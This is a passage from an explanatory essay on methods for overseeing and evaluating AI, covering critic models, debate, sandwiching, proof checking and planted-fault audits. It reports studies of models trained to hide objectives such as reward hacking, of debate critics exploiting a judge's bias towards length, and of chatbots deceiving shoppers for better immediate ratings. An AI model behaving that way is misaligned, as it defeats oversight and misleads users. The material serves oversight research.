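An AI can also look for faults and leave a person to decide whether they are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to look for faults in computer code. It takes a request and the code written in response, and comments on the lines with possible faults.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings for RLHF. The planted bugs let contractors check whether a critique had found a known bug, when they might otherwise have preferred one that merely sounded expert.

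CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The first result is stronger evidence because the planted bugs serve as something like an answer key, whereas the second result again measures human approval.

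CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. Planted bugs are also limited to faults a contractor can think of, so a critic that finds them may still miss faults no contractor would recognise.

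### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments over several rounds, so the judge hears criticism of both sides before picking a winner. The method relies on the hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

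*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate, which were mixed. Short debates about stories did not help human judges in 2022. In later experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate was not consistently better than letting an AI judge answer the question directly.

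In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who already held a view, recruiting 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Judges' accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for those who accepted the consensus but only about 5 points for the sceptics, a difference that was not statistically significant.

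Consultancy is an easy method to beat, because real assistants are usually right more than half the time. It is harder to beat simply showing the judge the answer that the AI favours. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had done so. In one of their experiments, showing people arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. Jain and colleagues included a one-round debate among their nine forms of help, and raters did slightly worse with it than without help. The raters had to read two full reports, and may have given up and ignored them.

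Carro and colleagues tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards, while accuracy under consultancy hardly changed (from 51.3% to 48.8%). The rise was statistically significant, but the judges had started below chance, partly because the researchers recruited many people with mistaken beliefs about the topics. A debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. With about 90 judges, 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and the final gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

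Combining the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, while group discussion after the debate did not help. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that using debate to produce training rewards helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite a study of four oversight games in which the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw got stronger.

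All these experiments used debate to judge answers that a model had already learned to give. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate during training. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems and learned to criticise its own solutions, while a weaker Gemini model was the judge. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

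Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, much as the gold score did in earlier work on reward models. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

This worked only when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Debate can protect a judge from one player's tricks, but it also gives the other player a reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge in this experiment was an AI, and nobody yet knows how people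 would fare against a critic trained to persuade them.

### Sandwiching

Methods for judging answers that people can't judge alone are hard to test, because someone has to know the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without help from the experts, who then grade the results. The ordinary people represent future supervisors, who may all be less capable than the AI systems they oversee.

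In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first, simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants talked to an unreliable chatbot, then answered exam questions or questions about a story they had no time to finish. They scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. Each task's results came from only four people, after the researchers excluded one person per group who did too well unaided.

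Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the chatbot when they didn't. This would produce better scores than either the person or the chatbot could get alone, even if nobody detected a mistake by reasoning about it, and the advantage would shrink as models came to know everything their users knew. When Recchia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on specialised topics, people with a chatbot scored 71%, while the AI alone scored 75%.

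Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask an AI to write software that they could not check themselves, and aims for results close to those under expert supervision. Because expert judgement defines success here, a mistake that the experts share goes unnoticed, as it would with any trusted labels.

The fact-checking study has the same structure. As Bridgers explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, the raters are weaker fact-checkers than the AI, which is weaker than the experts. The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% amounts to about 38 sentences, all among the 280 on which the AI was least sure. If the trained fact-checkers and the crowdworkers tended to believe the same unreliable websites, showing those websites to the crowdworkers would have made them agree with the answer key more often without making them more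 accurate. The researchers reviewed some of the key's labels by hand and found them very accurate, which makes this problem less likely, but their review also relied on human judgement.

Bowman and colleagues hope that repeated experiments will eventually produce methods reliable enough to use without experts. Developers would then use these methods on tasks that no expert can grade, and would have to assume that a method that works below the experts' level also works above it.

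## Tests that do not ask for a rater's opinion

Some tests check a system's work against something other than a person's opinion of it. A computer can run a program or check a proof, researchers can plant a fault so that they know the answer in advance, and later events can show whether advice was good. When none of this is possible, AI models can search each other's answers for errors that a person can confirm. All these methods still rely on human judgement somewhere, but usually on an easier judgement than which of two answers is better.

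### Program tests and proof checkers

Wen and colleagues used program tests as an answer key, because how convincing the code looks doesn't affect the result. The result still depends on who chose the tests. A program that fails on 5% of possible inputs has a 17% chance of passing 34 tests picked at random, and one that fails on 1% has a 71% chance. A program can also pass by listing the expected outputs instead of computing them.

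A proof checker can verify a claim for every case at once. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. It rejects an argument with a gap, however persuasive, and nobody has to be able to follow the whole proof.

By 2026, AI models could find research-level proofs and write them in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an unreleased model, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist (a central question in group theory) and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September. They showed that the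 Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. According to Scientific American, the proof's Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness".

But a correct proof may prove the wrong statement. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of OpenAI's release by the company noze, points out that the kernel checks only the statement written in Lean. A person has to read that statement and decide whether it is the conjecture in the title. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, for example, so an author who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of something they didn't mean. Missing proofs and extra axioms are easier to catch. noze found that the ten main files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean, and relied only on the three standard axioms.

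Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, doubt that formal proofs solve the problem of testing AI. If an AI's formal proof is short, they argue, people could have checked it informally, and if it is too long to inspect, people have to trust the AI they wanted to test. This seems wrong, because the proof checker's kernel checks a proof in the same way whoever wrote it. People have to trust the kernel and read the theorem and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Marro and colleagues are more convincing when they say that many important tasks are hard to formalise. For example, nobody knows how to write a theorem stating that a reply would comfort a grieving user.

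### What a checked proof leaves out

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

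Solving a famous problem used to require a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. They also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions quickly without any of this following, and that mathematicians will never absorb the ideas in them.

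One of OpenAI's ten results illustrates their point. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the manuscript explains routine material at length but introduces the crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. Yuen acknowledges the Lean proof but says it provides no understanding.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But Nguyen argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to be able to interpret AI proofs too.

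Both sides agree on what Lean checks, but they disagree about whether anyone has learned anything from a correct proof, which Lean can't determine. A developer could ask mathematicians to rate how illuminating a proof is, but the mathematicians might mistake smooth writing for insight, as other raters mistake confidence for accuracy. It would probably be better to test whether people who read the proof can then solve a related problem.

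### Planted faults

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model, so that they know the right answer in advance. One team trains the model to have a hidden objective, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting a high reward in unintended ways, and the model had also learned to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

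Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor on 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each one in four models. They trained each model on either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

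The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model decided whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a helper model write many different texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format.

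Chat alone was usually enough for the auditor to find flattery, which showed up in ordinary answers. It identified a related behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64 audits by chat alone, but in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations generated by a program called Petri. Yet the summaries lowered its success across all behaviours to 30.9%, because it relied on them and questioned the models less, a mistake similar to one raters can make when they see an AI's verdict.

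These results measure how often an auditor finds a real fault, though allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient. They don't show how often it would report a fault in a model that has none, since every model in the set had a planted fault. False alarms could be a serious problem with some tools. When the researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%.

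The value of such a test also depends on whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Suppose auditors find half of the planted faults in a system and six natural ones. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the system probably has about 12 natural faults. But if auditors find only a fifth of natural faults, it has about 30, and they can't tell from the audit which figure is right.

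Results from the 56 models indicate how large this uncertainty is. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is closest to the models that companies will need to audit. They suspect that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model.

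Researchers also rely on human judgement when they choose which faults to plant. They can plant only faults they have thought of, so a high success rate provides little evidence about faults that nobody has imagined, or about behaviour that researchers consider good but would reject if they understood it better.

### Judging advice by its consequences

Some advice is hard to check when it is given but easy to check later. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people who used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings became much less satisfied once they learned whether their purchase suited them. Training on later ratings prevented this drop.

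Liang and colleagues explain the difference by treating an immediate rating as a forecast. The shopper predicts how good the purchase will be, using beliefs that the chatbot has just influenced. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the feature the shopper needs. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has the feature and the shopper becomes 95% sure of it, the two values are:

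what the shopper expects = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

what the purchase is worth on average = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.60

An honest answer that leads the shopper to buy nothing is worth 0, so immediate ratings reward the false claim and later ratings penalise it.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulating the consequences during training removes the incentive to deceive, even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. For example, a chatbot might convince a shopper that a television has a feature it lacks, but the simulated television would still lack that feature. The chatbot could still learn the simulator's mistakes, because recommending a product that the simulator wrongly treats as suitable will earn good ratings.

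Training on later ratings also helped somewhat outside shopping. It raised the average score on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43.

The human study also shows that the same kind of rating can be informative about one system but not another. Among people who used the chatbot trained on later ratings, immediate satisfaction was correlated with the actual value of their purchase. There was no significant correlation among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Developers who validated immediate ratings on the first, more honest chatbot would have been wrong to assume that the ratings worked equally well for the second.

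Later ratings can also miss bad advice, because only people who had bought something learned whether the product met their needs. A chatbot that talked people out of good purchases would not have lost points for it. The researchers' separate measure of value covers this case better, because a suitable purchase scores higher than buying nothing. But that measure works because the researchers had assigned each shopper a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and decided how to weigh it against price.

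Outside an experiment, people's needs are less clear and consequences are harder to trace. A patient who recovers after following a chatbot's advice might have recovered anyway, and it may take years to learn whether career advice was good. Someone must also decide which consequences count and how long to wait for them.

### Criticism where no answer key exists

Many difficult questions have no known answer, no program that can check a proposed answer, and no consequences that would soon reveal a mistake. For such cases, Marro and colleagues propose accepting an answer as correct if other AI models can't demonstrate a specific error in it. They call such an answer "critique-resilient".

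Confirming an error is often easier than confirming that something is correct, and the method relies on this. A mathematician who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check a counterexample to one of its steps. Debate between AI models uses the same idea, but a debate judge has to pick the better-supported answer, while the judge in this method decides only whether one objection is valid.

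The test has three stages:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. Every other model then looks for a flaw in the question or the answer, and a single successful objection removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or objects that it is wrong or too obscure to check.
3. If there is an objection, the two models can debate it for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote on it, and if they disagree, a person with an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science decides.

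Marro and colleagues score the results with a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ)

β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder this question is than that writer's average. With β = 2, α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the answer has a σ(0.5), or 62%, chance of surviving. The method therefore estimates the difficulty of a question from the results, without asking a person to judge it.

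The α score combines two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors. When a question's writer finds no error in an answer, the question may have been easy, or the writer may have missed a mistake. The results can't distinguish these explanations, just as comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's liking for its length.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models on questions from 44 areas of mathematics and ranked them using 1,897 attempts. Scores calculated from some of the questions predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the most common outcome. The ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions that have answer keys. However, scores in one competition ranged from 6% for GPT-3.5 to between 89% and 96% for four other models. Any reasonable test would separate GPT-3.5 from those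 four, so the correlations are weaker evidence that the method can rank the strongest models.

The researchers also examined whether a judge could be much weaker than the models being tested. The ranking hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced people as the final judges. But people had to settle only 44 disputes over answers, about 2% of the attempts, so replacing them could have had little effect. Better evidence is that GPT-5.4, a stronger model, agreed with GPT-3.5's verdict on 95% of critiques but considered only 16% of GPT-3.5's own answers correct. This suggests that criticising answers is much easier than producing them, though GPT-5.4 may also make errors as a judge.

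The main weakness is that an answer counted as correct if the model that wrote the question accepted it, and no other model had a chance to criticise it. Of the 1,819 answers that models submitted, 1,201 passed this way. If the two models made the same mistake, the wrong answer counted as correct.

Marro and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. Only 4.2% of pairs contradicted each other, and between the four strongest models the figure was at most 0.4%. A contradiction is a good sign that at least one answer is wrong, but two answers can share an error without contradicting each other. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so the low figure for the strongest models is only partly reassuring.

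People still decide whether an error is serious or minor, and whether an answer is too obscure to check. Marro and colleagues warn against using the method where an error can't be shown with a short demonstration that others can check. This may rule out ethical reasoning, creative writing and policy analysis. Where the method does apply, answers that pass today may fail when stronger critics re-examine them later, which the researchers count as an advantage.

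### When a test changes the meaning of its target

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that a benchmark can change what researchers mean by an ability, until they mean whatever the benchmark measures. To build the benchmark, they have to decide what counts as evidence of the ability. They then treat a good score as proof that a system has the ability, design systems that score well, and neglect approaches whose strengths the benchmark can't measure.

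Kalaitzidis calls this circularity and distinguishes it from Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, the target stays fixed and the measure moves away from it, so anyone with independent access to the target can see the gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could plot the rise and fall of the gold score because its definition never changed. In circularity, the target moves towards the measure until the gap disappears.

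Suppose developers first use "helpful" to describe answers that leave people better off, and measure helpfulness by win rate. If a critic then shows that high-scoring answers leave people worse off, that is an example of Goodhart's law. But if "helpful" later comes to mean "wins comparisons", the same finding no longer counts as evidence that the answers are unhelpful.

Kalaitzidis supports the argument with a close reading of a proposal for "autonomous learning" by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who want AI systems that keep learning from the world without people managing the process. They suggest testing this by counting how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of speech it needs to acquire language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass these tests by fitting statistical patterns very efficiently, without the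 continuous feedback from its surroundings that some of the theories cited in the proposal require.

This criticism of the proposed tests is reasonable, but it is weak evidence for circularity. It shows that a test can be narrower than the claim it is meant to support. Showing that a test has changed the meaning of a term would require comparing how researchers used the term before and after adopting the test. Kalaitzidis also wants tests to reveal the mechanism behind a system's success. That matters for a claim about how the system learns, but much less to someone who only wants correct answers.

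It is still useful to ask whether tests that don't use raters are circular. Proof checking resists circularity well, because definitions fix a theorem's meaning regardless of how many theorems have been proved. The meaning of progress in mathematics can change, though. The medallists can still say what they think is missing, so for now their complaint fits Goodhart's law better. The problem would become circular if universities and funders began to treat the number of solved problems as progress itself. Nguyen's examples show that standards sometimes change for good reasons, so a change of meaning doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

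Tests with planted faults risk making "safe" mean "free of the faults auditors know how to find". Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their 56 models to develop the auditing tools, which is a sensible way to improve the tools but also fits them to the chosen faults. Consequences are harder to redefine, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. But a score based on one requirement and a price could still narrow the idea of good advice, since it would give no credit to a chatbot that helped someone realise they didn't need a television.

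Critique-based testing is the most exposed to this problem because it defines a correct answer as one that survives critique. Marro and colleagues caution that survival does not prove an answer right, but that caveat no longer helps if developers later report the share of surviving answers as a model's accuracy.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recommends that major evaluations expire unless someone shows that they still measure what they were meant to. Warning signs would include scores that improve while real-world results do not. Kalaitzidis accepts that new tests can fail in the same way, even the open-ended game worlds that *The Evaluation Trap* suggests for testing autonomous learning. Reviewing a test therefore requires a description of its purpose that doesn't refer to its scores. Such a description is fairly easy to write when the test covers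 a proof or a product feature, but for helpfulness someone has to say what people want.

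## Whether people can be wrong about what they value

A novelist might tell a chatbot that honest criticism matters more than encouragement, then give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises a weak chapter and a thumbs-down to one that explains its faults. The developer has no answer key for checking which the novelist really values. The ratings may be a lapse, or the novelist may only want to be someone who values criticism. The developer still has to choose whether to train on the stated preference or the ratings, and if people are the only authority on their own values, the developer can only ask the novelist again.

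### Authority by definition

Some of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the fact-checking study have argued that people will always have a part in checking AI systems, however capable they become. An AI may be more accurate than any rater on questions of fact. But human values are held by people, so an action that no human would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, is by definition not in line with those values. On this view, raters can still be wrong, because people who are short of time or expertise can misjudge what their own values imply. They may need deliberation or help from AI to work it out.

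The definition is hard to reject, but it establishes less than it seems to. It rules out only actions that nobody would endorse, and among eight billion people somebody would endorse almost anything. It also leaves the best conditions undefined. The novelist might reach different conclusions after a talk with a friend, a philosophy seminar or a religious retreat, and choosing between them is itself a judgement about values. People also aren't necessarily the only source of information about facts they have authority over. A person's favourite song depends entirely on that person, but a close friend may be able to name it without asking.

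In a public exchange with the researchers about this argument, a critic agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but thought it a mistake to respond to their errors by trying to make them more accurate. People are not very consistent even in neutral conditions, and their conclusions depend on what they have read and on the framing of the arguments, so there may be no single accurate answer. Someone might also regard snap judgements as an important part of being human. The critic wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement.

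The inconsistency is real, as the harm scores for the two reactor prompts in PluriHarms showed. But an AI that is robust to such differences has to treat some of them as noise and others as values, and the ratings don't show which are which. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that makes the difficulty precise. Researchers often assume that people choose an option c with a probability that depends on its value to them, U(c):

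P(c) ∝ e^(β·U(c))

β is how reliably the person picks the more valuable option. If answer A is worth 1 more than answer B and β is 0.8, the person picks A 69% of the time. But so does someone to whom A is worth 1 less and whose β is −0.8, meaning that they tend to pick what they value least. The second explanation is absurd, yet it fits the choices equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. The critic's approach therefore needs an assumption about which human behaviour counts as error. People would have to supply it, which brings back the question of whose judgement to trust.

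### Predicting a committee's verdict

The critic also argued that people may not need to meet. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict and treat the prediction as feedback. This might be safer, because an AI can try to manipulate a committee of real people. The researchers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without asking people. They accepted that a predictor that had passed such a check would need less human input, but thought checks would have to continue, since values change and a system may behave differently in use than in testing.

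Their reply works, but it supports a weaker claim than their original one. It shows that people must give some verdicts, perhaps on a small sample, as with the trusted labels that correct an automated judge. The critic's proposal also fails to prevent errors from being exploited. A predicted committee would be a more careful kind of reward model, and an AI that searched thousands of proposals for one the committee approved would still tend to find those it approved by mistake. A perfect prediction would not solve this, because it would reproduce the real committee's mistakes.

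Researchers have begun to test the idea against real panels. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave each of six AI models the details of 498 real survey respondents, such as age, occupation and party. Each model played all of these people, who read arguments from both sides and debated in groups of six. Among members of the real panel who chose a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before a three-day session and 59.2% after it. In the simulations it ended between 31% and 49%, so all six simulated panels reached the opposite verdict.

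All the models could name the real panel's decision when asked directly, so they did not fail because they didn't know it. The debates also had little effect on the result. When each simulated person saw only their own earlier statements, final support was within 9 points of the figure after a debate.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found similar failures using America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters deliberated about policy. The voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a 0–10 scale after the event. GPT-5.1's imitations of them became 0.50 points more hostile after reading balanced briefings. Three other models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and a fifth hardly moved. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points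 in both models tested, so the models seem to have reacted to something other than the arguments.

Neither experiment refutes the critic, who was talking about much more capable AI. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and their short debates left out the expert presentations and questions that were part of the real session. But both support the researchers' reply, because the predictions could be seen to be wrong only by comparing them with real people's answers. Matching averages would not be enough to show that a predictor works. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) finds that simulated respondents can reproduce average effects but provide little information about which individuals differ from the average, and a close vote may depend on those individuals.

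### Standards other than preference

Both sides of this exchange base the standard on what people value. Other researchers doubt that people's preferences, at least as developers observe them, should be the final standard.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to training AI on observed human behaviour. They argue that biases that more data can't remove become part of the model, and that these are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. They would rather start from explicit principles, because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. They cite the PRISM study, in which the preferences people showed in conversations with models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand.

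That gap resembles the novelist's, and it doesn't show which side is right. People sometimes state ideals they would not want applied to themselves. People also write the principles, so a shared bias can enter there too. Still, a written principle is easier to inspect and dispute than a bias spread over thousands of comparisons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, and that these preferences change with the context. They propose that an AI system follow standards appropriate to its role, agreed on by everyone with a stake in it. A pharmacy's chatbot, for instance, should mention a dangerous drug interaction even if the customer would rather not hear about it. Raters would then judge which answer better meets the standard, rather than which is more appealing. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), raters'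 comparisons are already best understood as judgements of this kind. The paper adds that training data capture a single moment, while people and norms keep changing.

This view explains why customer satisfaction can be a poor test of a pharmacy chatbot. But someone still has to decide whether an answer meets the standard, and the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers disagreed about what "boundaries" required even though they used the same written scale. Negotiation can protect against one group's bias, but not much against one that all the participants share.

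The most far-reaching doubt is that the whole species may share biases. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt a thought experiment about a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave them a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolution may have shaped our values similarly, by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were right. Philosophers have used such arguments against particular values, including retribution and favouring our own species. If one of these arguments is sound, a larger or more careful panel will not necessarily remove the error.

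Dale and Saad show that people can be wrong about what they value even if right and wrong depend on human attitudes. Suppose that the right values are those people would hold after reflecting with full information. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong may then be mistaken, because reflection might lead them to give up the belief, perhaps once they understood how it had evolved. People would be infallible about their values only if the standard were whatever they wanted at that moment, and few developers want to measure that.

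Evolutionary arguments are extremely controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, and the most sweeping version would leave no values to train an AI towards. They suggest a "parliament" of AI models with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. Failing to act is usually easier to correct than acting on a mistaken change of values. But the safeguard would be weak if the members made the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that capable models often do.

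### Asking under better conditions

People may be wrong about their values, but the way researchers ask can still make their answers better or worse. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, is meant to show what the public would think if it had time and information. Organisers poll a representative sample, provide balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts, and then poll the same people again.

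In October 2023, Meta and Stanford used this method to ask people how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend deliberating on 38 proposals, such as whether a chatbot should have to reveal that it is a bot. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating.

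The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in those two countries. The views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together.

Greater awareness of bias looks like learning. The warmer view of AI is harder to interpret, because the share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points. Some may have changed their minds because they tried one rather than because of the arguments they heard. Only 39% of those invited took part, and all of them had already expressed an interest. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, but weighting can't fully correct for a difference in enthusiasm.

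Even a lasting change of view does not show that the later view is better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses which preference an AI should follow when people's moral choices change over time. People may weigh many considerations at first, then use a simpler rule as they make more choices. The simpler rule could be their settled view, or it could leave out something they cared about when they were still considering all the information. A developer has to decide which explanation is more plausible in each case.

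Deliberation is also far too slow for ordinary ratings. The forum covered 38 proposals in a weekend, whereas InstructGPT's raters had tens of thousands of prompts. Deliberation is better suited to setting the standards that raters or model judges then apply. The DeepMind researchers suggested that an AI could turn a panel's answers into a draft set of rules and show what the rules would mean in practice. The panel would criticise the draft, and the AI would revise it and point out criticisms that contradicted each other.

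People on a panel can also express conditions that a choice between two answers would not record. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants were cautious about using AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) in medicine and finance, but were open to them with safeguards such as asking for approval before completing an action.

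Individual reflection requires fewer resources. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research in which people who had to consider trade-offs gave more stable and revealing accounts of what they wanted. In Li, Qian and colleagues' *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 1,173 people discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. Members of some groups first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their assumptions and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. These groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of groups that had watched an unrelated video, so the average chatbot group scored higher than roughly 62% of the video groups.

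The scores covered qualities such as justification and respect, so they don't show whether the groups reached better conclusions. The same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of talking. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and, for 108 messages, against human judgement, which makes this bias less likely.

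### A regress of evaluators

Better conditions improve a judge, but someone then has to judge the improvement. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a limit on how far this can go. A judge's verdict on a case s depends only on P(s), what the judge perceives of it. So for any two cases s and s′:

if P(s) = P(s′), then verdict(s) = verdict(s′)

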